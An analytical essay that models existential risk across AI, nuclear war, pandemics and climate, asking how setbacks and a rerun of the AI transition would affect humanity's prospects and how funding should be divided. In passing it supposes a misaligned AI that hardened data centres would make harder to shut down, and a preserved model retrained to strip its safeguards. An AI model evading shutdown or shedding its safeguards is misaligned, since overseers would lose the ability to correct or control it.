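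Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also gather good intelligence, avoid falling far behind, and disperse, hide and defend its AI infrastructure to make it harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends resilience rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

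Resilience has the clearest benefit for q, because dispersed and protected data centres make it more likely that some aligned systems survive a war. A country can also start building such data centres without its rivals' consent. But the same protection would make a misaligned AI harder to shut down, which could raise p. Mazarr also assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no moment at which one side gains complete dominance. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI could surpass top experts before 2028, governments may have less time to adjust than Mazarr assumes.

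Patell and Guest focus on how the United States could reassure its rivals. It could make public promises, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern its AI systems, or change who can authorise the use of those systems in war. "Foreclosure guarantees", measures that make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy its rivals, would be better still. Promises are weaker because the gains from breaking them could be enormous and a future government might have different aims.

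Credible restraint would reduce the risk of a pre-emptive war and of tyranny. But a sole power that had promised to respect other countries' sovereignty couldn't take away their nuclear weapons by force. A restrained monopoly might therefore lower q by less than MacAskill's argument suggests, though it would be much safer in other ways.

Rivals might also share control over the most dangerous uses of AI. In the volume edited at RAND, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems visibly different from civilian ones, for example through special hardware or watermarks. Inspectors could then verify arms control more easily, without access to every civilian data centre. Fearon thinks the United States and China also share an interest in keeping AI-enabled weapons away from terrorists. Root (2026) uses game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies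 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* to show how shared dangers such as misuse could support cooperation on nonproliferation. Limiting dangerous systems to a few actors would reduce the part of q that comes from small groups, but this is hard because civilian AI is useful for both medicine and weapons.

Actual diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected a meeting by November. The American name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", makes the agreement sound more ambitious than it is. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese announcement just calls it AI (*U.S. And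 China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The channel might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side can build.

### Which work matters more in each world?

A multipolar future raises the value of preventing nuclear war more than the value of work on other non-AI risks. Suppose, as in the earlier 50-year estimates, that nuclear war contributes 5.9% to q after an arms race between rivals but only 0.3% under a sole power that makes war less likely. With p₂ at 20%, nuclear war then adds about 1.1 percentage points of existential risk in the multipolar world and 0.05 in the unipolar one. Someone who gives the multipolar case a 70% chance should expect nuclear war to add about 0.8 points.

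That expectation is a reason to support arms control now, since nobody knows which world will emerge. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the most advanced American models were months ahead of China's. Patell and Guest note that a small lead could grow quickly once AI speeds up its own development. Even if the world becomes unipolar, a pre-emptive war could be most likely in the years before it does.

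Pandemic defence matters whether one power or several hold superintelligence. If several do, states might develop pathogens as weapons, and competing developers would each have to keep dangerous systems secure. A sole power could restrict access to dangerous AI more easily, but it would still face terrorists, laboratory accidents and rebels with access to a laboratory. It would also have strong reasons to protect the crews who run its power stations and data centres, because no other country's aligned systems could take over if its own failed.

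The value of climate work depends much less on the number of AI powers. A sole power would avoid disputes over the global temperature. These could be bitter if one country cooled the planet in a way that reduced another's rainfall. But even with rival powers, warming would affect q mainly through war, and work on war would address that danger more directly.

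## Would a second attempt be harder or easier than the first?

If a setback destroys aligned ASI, the lasting harm depends on r, the chance of recovery, and p₂, the risk in the second attempt.

### Would civilisation recover?

MacAskill estimates that r is well over 95%, even with only 8 million survivors. Very few people have studied the question seriously. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, Rodriguez may have spent more time on it than anyone else.

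*What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (Rodriguez, 2022) considers survivors who have lost both industry and farming. Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, so Rodriguez expects it to return within years if the climate is stable. Industrialisation is harder to judge because it has happened only once. Some historians think Rome or Song dynasty China came close to industrialising, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Her best guess is that a farming society would need 10,000 years on average to industrialise, or 90,000 years if Britain was very lucky.

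Survivors would have advantages that early farmers lacked, including scrap metal, old machines to study, and books about germs and crop rotation. Rodriguez guesses that these would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster. Recovery would then take 100–3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000–33,000 years on her pessimistic one. During that time, a natural disaster could kill everyone left. Using a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, she estimates a 97% to 99.99% chance of avoiding this.

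These percentages cover only the risk of natural extinction before industry returns, and they assume that industry would return eventually if people survived long enough. They also depend on the extinction rate. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 33,000 years would be only about 9%, though the researchers who calculated that rate consider it almost certainly too high.

When Rodriguez posted her draft on the EA Forum, more than two years after writing it, she warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She also said permanent stagnation now seemed somewhat more likely to her, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. This should lower r only slightly, since Halstead put the chance of even 6°C of warming at well under 1%. One commenter thought recovery would be faster than she had estimated, and expected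 most collapsed societies to be well into twentieth-century technology within ten years.

In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Beckstead (2015) is more cautious than MacAskill and calls recovery only "significantly more likely than not". The Black Death came before the rapid progress of recent centuries, and the world wars and the 1918 flu each killed 5% of the world's population or less. So nobody has seen how modern science and industry respond to a much larger loss, and historians disagree about what made them grow. The economic historian Joel Mokyr told Beckstead that without Europe's unusual scientific culture, no country would ever have developed computers. Survivors would at least know that this culture had existed and what it had achieved.

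Rebuilding industry would not be enough for another AI transition. Arepo notes that Rodriguez's estimate covers recovery only to about the level of early nineteenth-century England. Advanced chips require a much larger economy, and 8 million people growing at 1% a year would take about 700 years to reach today's population. But most setbacks would be far less severe than a fall to 8 million people. Even the worst nuclear famine modelled by Xia and colleagues would leave about 3 billion people alive.

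An r of 90–98% seems reasonable, with the lower end for the most destructive catastrophes. With r in that range and p₂ at 10%, a setback after aligned ASI lowers humanity's long-run chance of success by 12 to 19 percentage points. If r were only 75%, which Beckstead's wording would allow, the loss would be about 33 points.

### Phosphorus, metals and other depleted resources

Later civilisations might lack phosphorus as well as coal. Crops need phosphorus, and modern farming washes much of it into the sea. Rodriguez doesn't expect this to prevent recovery, because small farms can use crushed animal bones, and mineral deposits should last for several more centuries. To make better fertiliser from bones, survivors would need sulphuric acid. People have already dug up most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur, so survivors would have to extract sulphur from pyrite, which is common but requires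 more chemistry.

Metals would be easier to find at first, because ruined cities are full of them. Rodriguez expects survivors to melt down scrap long before they need to smelt ore. Arepo, in *fruit picking as an existential risk*, thinks this advantage would fade. Much of today's refined metal could corrode into scattered particles within about 500 years. Recycling loses metal too. If people reused their metal every decade and lost 5% each time, about half would be gone after 130 years. Scrap would therefore help a civilisation that recovered within a century or two much more than one that took a millennium. Rodriguez thinks there are enough natural resources for one recovery or even a few, but is much less sure about many.

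Arepo also estimates how much a longer time of perils would hurt later civilisations that were short of resources. If the yearly risk of collapse is 0.3% and a civilisation needs 155 years to get from its first nuclear weapons to safety, it has a 63% chance of avoiding collapse on the way. If scarcity makes this take 1.4 times as long, the chance falls to 52%, and if it takes four times as long, to 16%. These figures cover every kind of collapse, so they don't estimate p₂ for alignment. Expensive metals and energy might help with alignment by slowing the growth of computing power, but the slower pace would also leave more years in which a war could happen.

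### What alignment knowledge would survive?

MacAskill thinks a collapsed civilisation would lose almost everything it knew about alignment unless people made a special effort to preserve it. Most of this knowledge exists only as digital files. Consumer solid-state drives may start to lose data after a few years without power. Hard drives keep data longer, but their moving parts fail. An archive in the Arctic holds software on film that should last 500–1,000 years, but survivors might not have the equipment to read it.

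Even if the files of an aligned AI survived, people would need working chips and matching operating systems, drivers and other software to run it. Some machines won't start without contacting a company's licence server. MacAskill therefore sees very little chance that a later civilisation could simply switch the old system back on.

Experts know many things they have never written down, such as which training methods work in practice and how to interpret a model's strange behaviour. Farming skills would probably survive a catastrophe because so many people have them, but few people specialise in alignment. If there were 1,000 alignment specialists and a catastrophe killed 99% of people at random, about ten specialists would remain, and they would probably live far apart and spend most of their time finding food.

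MacAskill's readers were more hopeful about the files. One pointed out that data can outlast any device if people keep copying it. Copying a few gigabytes of research papers costs almost nothing, and it would become impossible only if survivors couldn't make new storage devices before the last old ones failed. That could easily happen, because a 100-year setback in 2050 would return technology to the level of 1950, before anyone could make a flash drive. Survivors would then have to keep old devices working for decades or print what mattered.

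Another reader thought the most important ideas about AI could fit into a small book, if later engineers were willing to work hard to apply them. Books are likely to survive. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, including about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and are unlikely to take part in a nuclear war. But those libraries hold far more about medicine and physics than about alignment. She also warns that people can lose a skill even when examples of it survive. For example, builders had largely forgotten how to make concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing in Rome.

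Survivors would also have strong reasons to save the weights, the numbers that store what an AI has learned. One reader thought they would probably succeed, because the ASI could keep running on existing computers for a couple of decades and advise people on how to store its weights safely and how to make the few chips it needed. If this worked, there would be no second attempt. If the weights survived but nobody could run them for a century, later engineers might restart the old system instead of building a new one. But somebody could also retrain it to remove its safeguards, as people can with openly available models today.

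Matt Putz, another of the readers, expects a recovering society to invest heavily in retrieving lost knowledge. Historians would be fascinated by a more advanced predecessor, and anyone who learned which technologies had paid off could make a fortune. By the time the society was close to building AGI, it would also have much better tools for reading damaged drives. People could decode obscure file formats and find scattered copies, but they couldn't recover data that no longer existed on any device.

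A later society might not need the old records if it could rediscover how to align AI. Some current alignment methods, such as those based on reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding the behaviour people want), closely resemble the methods that make AI capable. If methods like these are enough to align ASI, anyone who learns to build it will probably also learn how to align it.

### Could saving the wrong knowledge make things worse?

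One reader suggested that the balance between capability knowledge (how to make AI powerful) and alignment knowledge matters more than the total amount of knowledge that survives. A society that kept its capability knowledge but lost its alignment knowledge could be in more danger than one that lost both, because it would reach ASI sooner without being any better at controlling it.

Knowledge of how to build advanced AI would plausibly survive a catastrophe better than knowledge of how to align it. The most useful fact about capability is that large neural networks work, which can be stated in one sentence and which millions of survivors would remember. A reliable way to align superintelligence may be much harder to summarise.

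McAleese estimates that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point, which allows a rough calculation of how surviving records would affect a second attempt. Suppose a society without records would take 40 years to get from its first computers to ASI, with people working on alignment throughout. If capability records cut this to 20 years, they would raise the risk by 20 points. Alignment records worth 30 years of research would more than offset that, leaving the risk 10 points lower than with no records. If they were worth only five years, the risk would be 15 points higher than with no records.

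The same reader later wondered whether capability knowledge might help after all, because researchers need capable systems to do useful alignment work. That depends largely on what limits the pace of AI. If a recovering society has plenty of chips and lacks only ideas, old papers on capability could bring ASI dangerously close. If it lacks chips, those papers wouldn't bring ASI much closer, but they would let researchers build and study better small models while the chip industry grew. After a severe collapse, chips would probably be the main limit for a long time.

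### Is alignment a matter of chance?

The formula for Sisyphus risk treats each attempt as an independent coin toss. Another of MacAskill's readers argued that alignment may not work this way. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which. The chance of heads on the first toss is 50%, but if it lands heads, every later toss will too. If alignment is like this coin, a civilisation that has succeeded once will succeed again, and reruns add no risk from alignment.

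Most people's beliefs about alignment lie between these extremes. Suppose someone is 80% confident that alignment is easy, with no risk of failure, and gives a 20% chance that it is hard, with a 50% risk in each attempt. For the first attempt:

p = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%

Success is more likely if alignment is easy, so it should make this person more confident that it is. The chance that alignment is hard, given one success, is:

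(0.2 × 0.5) / 0.9 = 11.1%

The risk in the rerun is half of that, since even hard alignment fails only half the time:

p₂ = 0.111 × 0.5 = 5.6%

The same reasoning works for any set of beliefs. If the true risk is x, the chance of succeeding once and then failing is (1 − x) × x. Averaging this over the possible values of x and dividing by the chance of the first success gives:

p₂ = p − V / (1 − p)

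Here V is the variance of x, which measures how widely the possible risks are spread around their average. In the example, V is 0.04. The table compares five sets of beliefs that all give a 10% risk in the first attempt.

| Belief about the risk in each attempt | Risk after one success | Risk after two successes | Sisyphus risk if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.90 points |
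| Equally likely to be 5% or 15% | 9.7% | 9.4% | 0.88 |
| 80% likely to be 0, 20% likely to be 50% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 0.50 |
| 90% likely to be 1%, 10% likely to be 91% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 0.17 |
| 90% likely to be 0, 10% likely to be 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Being unsure between 5% and 15% makes almost no difference to the Sisyphus risk. The risk shrinks only if people think alignment could be either very easy or very hard, and many researchers do think this. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* compares how hard alignment might be to inventing the steam engine, running the Apollo programme and solving P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. It argues that there isn't yet much evidence against alignment being about as hard as Apollo. These comparisons treat the difficulty as fixed but unknown. Even so, people could fail at an easy problem through carelessness, and the Apollo programme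 could have failed through bad luck.

A first success is also less informative if a different society makes the second attempt. The technical problem would be the same, but the builders might be more rushed or less careful. If the later society faced a 5% risk when alignment was easy and 80% when it was hard, p₂ would be 0.889 × 0.05 + 0.111 × 0.8, or about 13%. The worse conditions would then outweigh the good news from the first success.

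MacAskill accepted that reruns should be less risky than his formula implied, but replied that the same point weakens the case for alignment work today. If a takeover is almost certain or almost impossible and nobody can change that, alignment work achieves nothing. He thinks people deciding what to do should focus on the cases where their choices matter, which *different senses of alignment by default* calls "affectable worlds".

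His reply works best for the last row of the table. If no effort can change a risk of either 0 or 100%, neither alignment work nor preventing reruns helps avoid takeover. His reply is weaker in the 80/20 example. Cutting the risk in the hard case by a tenth, from 50% to 45%, still lowers p from 10% to 9%, as it would if the risk were pure chance. But cutting q by a tenth lowers total risk by 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.09, so preventing reruns loses almost half its value relative to alignment work.

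Another commenter strongly disagreed that worlds with safe AI are uninteresting. If AI goes well whatever people do, other catastrophes become the main threat to a good future. Reruns wouldn't matter much in such a world, but failure to recover from a catastrophe would. With p and q at 10% and r at 95%, failure to recover adds 0.45 percentage points of existential risk, even if every later attempt at alignment is certain to succeed.

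MacAskill also thinks pandemic risk depends more on chance than AI risk does. Whether someone releases a dangerous pathogen can vary from one run of history to the next, so surviving once is weaker evidence that people would survive again. A civilisation repeating the whole time of perils would therefore face much of the original pandemic risk, even if aligning AI had proved easy.

### Would the next society be wiser?

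MacAskill expects a rerun to be more dangerous because he thinks today's society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls that a low bar. If he is right, a society that replaced it would probably do worse because of regression to the mean, just as a student who gets an unusually high mark will probably get a lower one next time. In his example, with a 5% risk now and 20% in the rerun, the Sisyphus risk is 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if the risk in the rerun were also 5%.

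This calculation assumes that the later society inherits nothing from the present one. Rodriguez expects more continuity, because many institutions and norms have lasted for centuries despite changes in technology. If the later society kept half of today's advantage, its risk would be 12.5% and the Sisyphus risk would be about 1.2 percentage points. But she lists overestimating continuity as one way her research might be wrong.

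The catastrophe could also change people's values. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that it could destroy existing democracies and make the surviving culture less cooperative, trusting and open-minded. Beckstead worries that an authoritarian regime could take hold while science was stalled and later use advanced technology to make its power permanent.

If freer societies are more prone to global wars, the next society could be worse even if the present one is average. Suppose half of societies that reach ASI are free and half are authoritarian, and that setbacks cause 15% of the free ones and 5% of the authoritarian ones to collapse. Three quarters of the collapsed societies would be free, compared with perhaps half of their successors. If AI risk is 10% in free societies and 20% in authoritarian ones, the collapsed societies would have faced an average risk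 of 12.5%, while their successors would face 15%.

Both assumptions are open to doubt. A free society may be better at exposing unsafe AI projects, but an authoritarian government might find it easier to enforce a long pause. Authoritarian governments can also start wars, so they may be no less likely to collapse. A collapse could let people escape a bad regime, but it could also destroy a good one.

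The lessons survivors drew would depend on what caused the disaster. After a failed AI takeover, people would have good reason to fear AI. After a pandemic that destroyed a civilisation with aligned ASI, they might conclude that laboratories were dangerous and AI was safe. Putz expects survivors to discover early that their predecessors had built something like AGI, which would put AI on the political agenda much sooner than the first time. That could lead to better rules, but if the earlier AI had been aligned, that success could also make people overconfident.

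Estimates of p₂ therefore depend on why someone thinks the first attempt is likely to go well. Suppose two people put p at 5%. One agrees with MacAskill that this society is unusually careful and that most societies would face a 20% risk, so the Sisyphus risk is again 1.9 points. The other is 90% sure that alignment is easy and sees a 10% chance that it is hard and each attempt carries a 50% risk. One success lowers that person's estimate for the next attempt to 2.6%, so the Sisyphus risk is 0.25 points.

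## Which work does this favour, and by how much?

To compare work on climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, multiply the chance of each kind of setback by the damage it would do to humanity's long-run prospects. With p and p₂ at 10% and r at 95%, that damage is 4.5 percentage points for a setback before ASI and 14.5 for one after aligned ASI. The second figure needs a further factor of 0.9, because people have aligned ASI to lose only if the first attempt succeeds:

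Expected loss = 4.5 × (chance before ASI) + 0.9 × 14.5 × (chance after success)

The chances in the table are illustrative. The 3% for nuclear war is between the earlier 50-year estimates of 0.3% and 5.9%, and the 5% for pandemics is half of MacAskill's figure. The climate row assumes that ASI prevents warming from causing any later setback.

| Cause of the setback | Chance before ASI | Chance after success | Expected loss |
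|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 0.2% | 0% | 0.01 points |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 3% | 0.44 |
| Nuclear war, if ASI removes most of the later danger | 1% | 0.3% | 0.08 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1% | 5% | 0.70 |
| Engineered pandemic, if ASI removes most of the later danger | 1% | 0.5% | 0.11 |

These figures exclude direct extinction and the harm to people alive at the time. Anyone who cares about the victims has good reasons to prevent all three disasters, whatever happens with AI.

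The ranking depends mainly on the chance of a setback after success. In the first nuclear row, that chance accounts for 0.39 of the 0.44 points. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time in that row.

| Input | Range | Expected loss from nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Chance before ASI | 0.5% to 2% | 0.41 to 0.48 points |
| Chance after success | 0.3% to 6% | 0.08 to 0.83 |
| Chance of recovery (r) | 98% to 90% | 0.34 to 0.60 |
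| Risk in the later attempt (p₂) | 5% to 20% | 0.26 to 0.79 |

Climate change stays last under any of these changes. It would match the lower nuclear figure only if the chance of a climate setback before ASI were about 1.9%, nearly ten times the assumed chance. However, its expected loss would more than double if warming had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a setback after success with ASI.

How much good a dollar does depends on both the size of the risk and the share of that risk the dollar removes. On these figures, to do as much good as an equally expensive nuclear project, a climate project would have to remove about 50 times as large a share of its risk, or about ten times if ASI makes the world much safer from nuclear war. An exceptionally good climate project might still do more than an ineffective nuclear one. But climate change already attracts far more money than nuclear risk or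 biosecurity, so donors have probably funded more of its best opportunities.

One reader of MacAskill's draft thought its practical conclusions were "directionally correct, but maybe not a huge deal". The figures support this. Someone who counted only Ord's 0.1% for direct existential risk from nuclear war should treat nuclear war as roughly two to five times as important. But cutting the risk in the first attempt at alignment by a tenth would gain about one point, more than twice the gain from removing every nuclear setback in the table.

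### Should nearly everyone work on AI?

Siméon Campos argued on the EA Forum that longtermists, people who think most of the value at stake lies in the far future, should nearly all work on AI if they want to do as much good as possible. Campos argues that superintelligence will probably turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and that no other cause has such large upsides and downsides. It could kill everyone or speed up the growth of whatever people value. Some donors and researchers spread their effort across several causes because they are unsure which matters most. Campos thinks this makes sense only when the causes are comparably important, and that AI is still the best choice after its returns have diminished a good deal.

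One objection is that many people are better suited to other work. Campos replies that AI needs a very wide range of skills, including politics, project management, fundraising and even writing plausible fiction about AGI. This reply is more convincing for someone choosing a first career than for an established specialist. On the figures above, AI puts about 20 times as much at risk as nuclear war does, even with Ord's direct risk added. So to do as much good by staying in their field, an arms-control expert would have to remove a share of nuclear risk about 20 times as large as the share of AI risk they could remove by switching. That is possible for someone who has two decades of experience and contacts in arms control and would start as a beginner in AI.

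Another commenter pointed out that humanity has to survive until it builds AGI to benefit from it, and that a catastrophe would also affect when and how people built it. Campos answered that no danger besides AI is a literal extinction risk, because killing 99% of people is far easier than killing all of them. Stealthy pathogens might come closest, but Campos expects that within a few years metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, will make them much easier to detect.

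A commenter suggested that if humanity has a 90% chance of reaching a great future after a collapse, the collapse is still a tenth as bad as extinction. Campos replied that even then, pandemics would need more than a 5% chance of causing a collapse this century to justify drawing more than one longtermist in 20 away from AI. If a collapse is a tenth as bad as extinction, a 5% chance of collapse is as bad as a 0.5% chance of extinction, which is a twentieth of the 10% risk that Ord gives for AI.

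The rerun argument shows that the harm of a collapse depends on its timing, so the commenter's "a tenth as bad" is too high for a collapse before ASI and too low for one after. If each doubling of effort removes the same share of any risk, people should be divided among the risks in proportion to their size. That would put about 90% of people on AI using the higher figures for nuclear war and pandemics, and about 98% using the lower ones. Campos's 95% falls between them. If Ord is right that engineered pandemics also carry a direct existential risk of about 3.3%, the 90% drops to about 70%, but Campos thinks Ord's estimate is much too high.

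A higher risk from AI strengthens Campos's case. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields, the median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. If that were the risk in each attempt at alignment, AI's share would rise from 90% to 93%, even though setbacks after success would do more damage. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* warns that these respondents are more worried than experts in general, because people who aren't worried rarely become AI safety leaders.

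Some people go further than Campos and say that AI makes other work nearly useless, because it will either solve the other problems or kill everyone. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* (Rethink Priorities, 2025) rejects this as a general rule. AI can also make other work more valuable. For example, knowledge is currently the main obstacle to making biological weapons, so restricting the ingredients helps only a little. If AI removes that obstacle, the restrictions become much more useful. A commenter objected that this doesn't answer the main argument for AI work, which is that AI could matter more than everything else. That is a fair reply and also Campos's position. But another commenter reported that funding for existential risks other than AI has fallen dramatically. If returns diminish as described above, halving the money in a field doubles the value of the next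 dollar spent there.

### Quick measures or slow reforms?

Denkenberger, the co-founder of ALLFED, thinks short timelines should change what people do within each field more than how they rank the fields. In a comment on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (Häberli, 2025), Denkenberger argued for shifting away from work that takes a long time to have an effect, such as building new research fields, making major cuts to arsenals, or installing germicidal lamps and air filters widely. Denkenberger favoured early warning of pandemics, plans for expanding protection quickly after an outbreak, and ways to keep AI from triggering a nuclear war. For climate change, preparing for extreme weather on several continents at once would become more important relative to cutting emissions.

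This advice fits a world in which the danger ends soon after ASI. The rerun argument complicates it because protection is worth about three times as much after a success as before. Suppose ASI arrives in four years and the yearly chance of a setback stays constant until the danger ends. A quick measure works from the end of year one to the end of year six, while an equally effective reform takes ten years to complete but then lasts. The reform does more good than the quick measure if the danger continues for more than about nine years after ASI. It does between four and five times as much good if the danger continues for 20 years after ASI, but none if the danger ends within five.

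People who worry most about reruns therefore have the least reason to abandon slow reforms. They should discount these reforms for the chance that ASI makes them irrelevant, but a 50% chance would only halve their value. For example, Denkenberger lists air filters among the slow projects, while MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting on them early. A city-wide programme might come too late, but protecting hospitals, power stations and data centres first could take just a couple of years.

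### Archives and refuges

If efforts to prevent a setback fail, people can still improve the odds of the next attempt. MacAskill recommends printing the most important alignment research, along with general science, and storing it in several places. Acid-free paper and microfilm can last for centuries, and survivors could read them with simple tools. Quartz glass might last longer, but reading it takes a polarisation microscope and decoding software, which a collapsed society would probably not have.

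A reader asked MacAskill whether somebody should print AI safety papers, calling it "probably a dumb idea". MacAskill disagreed, because it would cost very little and might do a lot of good for the money. Printing 1,000 papers of 20 pages each for 100 sites would take two million pages, which would cost $100,000 at five cents a page, excluding storage.

The benefit is a lower p₂. Lowering p₂ by one percentage point reduces total existential risk by about 0.09 points with the higher chances in the first table, and by about 0.03 points with the lower chances. Lowering p₂ by a point is therefore worth between a fortieth and a tenth as much as lowering p by a point. An archive could still be an excellent purchase if it lowered p₂ by even a small fraction of a point, since alignment research that lowers p by a full point would cost far more than $100,000.

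But nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence, so an archive printed today can't contain the method that worked. It would help most after a setback that came before superintelligence. For the archive to help with a rerun, somebody would have to add the successful method soon after the transition and distribute it before any catastrophe. One reader suggested recording the most important safety papers every year. Another had already made a related downloadable archive but hadn't updated it for a couple of years, so keeping the collection current may be harder than printing it.

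MacAskill also recommends refuges, secure and well-supplied sites that could preserve advanced technology and knowledge through a global catastrophe. The refuge most people picture, a bunker that keeps a few hundred people alive, mainly guards against extinction, which MacAskill already considers unlikely after a war or pandemic. To prevent a rerun, a refuge would need power, spare chips, engineers and a working aligned system. If such refuges saved aligned ASI in a tenth of the setbacks that would otherwise destroy it, the gain would be about 0.1 points on the higher figures. A simpler refuge that raised r from 95% to 96% would gain nearly as much, about 0.08 points, because every setback carries some danger that civilisation never recovers. The simpler refuge would also help whether the catastrophe came before or after ASI.

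### Food without sunlight

Resilient foods, which need little or no sunlight, could limit a nuclear famine. Examples are mushrooms grown on wood, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares research and planning for such foods with work on AI safety.

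They estimated how much each dollar would increase the expected value of humanity's long-term future. Because the inputs are so uncertain, they gave each one a range and drew 32,000 random combinations. One version of the model took several key inputs from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other used the judgement of co-author Anders Sandberg. For AI safety they adapted an earlier model in which about 500 researchers work on the problem, each costs $6 million over a career, and doubling the total work would avert 3% of AI catastrophes.

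| | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Average cost of the preparation | $80 million | $40 million |
| Value of the next dollar, compared with AI safety | 400 times | 100 times |
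| Value of the 100 millionth dollar | 6 times | 3–4 times |
| Confidence that the next dollar beats AI safety | 98% | 99% |
| Confidence for the 100 millionth dollar | 84% | 93% |

The next dollar appears so cost-effective because the field had received less than $1 million in total. The estimate for the 100 millionth dollar is a better guide for anyone considering a serious programme.

The confidence figures reflect only the uncertainty inside the model. Of the 32 researchers surveyed, eight replied. Four of those were affiliated with ALLFED, which develops and promotes these foods, and two had also co-written the paper. Sandberg's version is in effect a survey of one person, although Denkenberger and colleagues say that Sandberg did not see the survey's inputs beforehand. The comparison also treats nuclear war and AI as independent, although a war could prevent people from building AGI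 or change who builds it.

Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst who reviewed the paper, raised the more basic problem that it compares resilient foods only with AI safety and never with doing nothing, so a weak case for AI safety could make a mediocre food programme look excellent. According to Reinstein (2023), in *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, Bates praised the paper's potential importance but thought it premature to move money away from AI on this evidence alone. Bates also questioned the lack of a discount rate and the assumption that distribution networks would survive a nuclear war. In the response published with the reviews of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, the authors agree that their cost estimate was probably too low, and say they wanted to attract more money to resilient foods, not to take it from AI safety.

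Replacing the survey's estimate of the damage with the nuclear figures from the first table gives a more cautious comparison. If spending $100 million on resilient foods prevented 30% of the expected loss from nuclear setbacks, it would gain 0.13 points if nuclear war stays dangerous after ASI (the higher figure) and 0.025 if it doesn't (the lower). The paper's AI model also counts the extra researchers each new one attracts. With a 10% risk from AI, $100 million spent on safety research would gain about 0.03 points. Resilient foods would then do four times as much good as AI safety in the first case and slightly less in the second. If the preparation costs $500 million instead, it does less good per dollar than AI safety in both cases.

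Even this depends on the guess that doubling AI safety work averts 3% of catastrophes, for which the paper gives a range of 0.1% to 10%. The paper also assumes that the danger ends with AGI, which probably understates the value of resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues expect AGI to cut short the foods' usefulness, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology. If MacAskill is right about the decades after ASI, the foods would still matter then, and a famine would do more harm.

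A backup food supply could in theory make governments less afraid of nuclear war and so less willing to limit their arsenals. The paper estimates that this would cancel only 0.4–4% of the benefit. There is also a strong case for resilient foods that doesn't depend on the far future. An earlier study estimated that preparing for smaller shocks, which reduce world food production by about a tenth, would cost $0.20–$400 per expected life saved.

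A loss of electricity would shut down data centres directly, unlike a loss of sunlight, which would leave most power stations running. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues were only 50–88% confident that spending about $40 million on preparing for a loss of electricity would be more cost-effective than AI safety work. They concluded that AI safety deserves more money overall.

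### Should donors save money until after ASI?

If AI is the last great danger, donors should spend nearly everything before it arrives. MacAskill thinks the possibility of a later setback makes it more reasonable to save some money, for instance in endowments that could pay for protection after the transition.

Saving a world from extinction achieves about 11% more if it has already survived a 10% risk from ASI, because it is worth that much more than a world that still faces the risk. The difference is much larger for setbacks that people can recover from. Preventing one gains 14.5 points after ASI, compared with 4.5 before. After allowing for the 10% chance that no world survives ASI to be protected, the same reduction in the chance of a setback is worth 2.9 times as much after ASI as before.

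One of MacAskill's readers replied that aligned AGI would probably create enormous wealth, so later protection might not need today's donors. Suppose other spending on preventing setbacks rises tenfold after ASI, and an extra dollar then does a tenth as much good. Money saved until then would have to grow about three and a half times to do as much good as it would if spent on protection before ASI. Shares in successful AI companies might grow that much, but cash would not. Rich governments might also neglect the problem, as they have neglected resilient foods, and saving would then look much better.

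The case for saving is weaker when spending now produces something that lasts. A food plan written in 2027 could still protect people in 2040, so it works both before and after ASI. Denkenberger and colleagues recommend spending most of the money for resilient foods within a few years, partly because a catastrophe could come at any time.

The collapse could also wipe out savings. This is a minor problem for donors who want to prevent a setback, since an 8% chance of losing the money first would reduce its expected value by at most 8%. It is a much bigger problem for donors who want to help survivors rebuild, because bank balances and shares would probably be worthless by then. These donors would have to spend the money on books, tools and food stores before the catastrophe.
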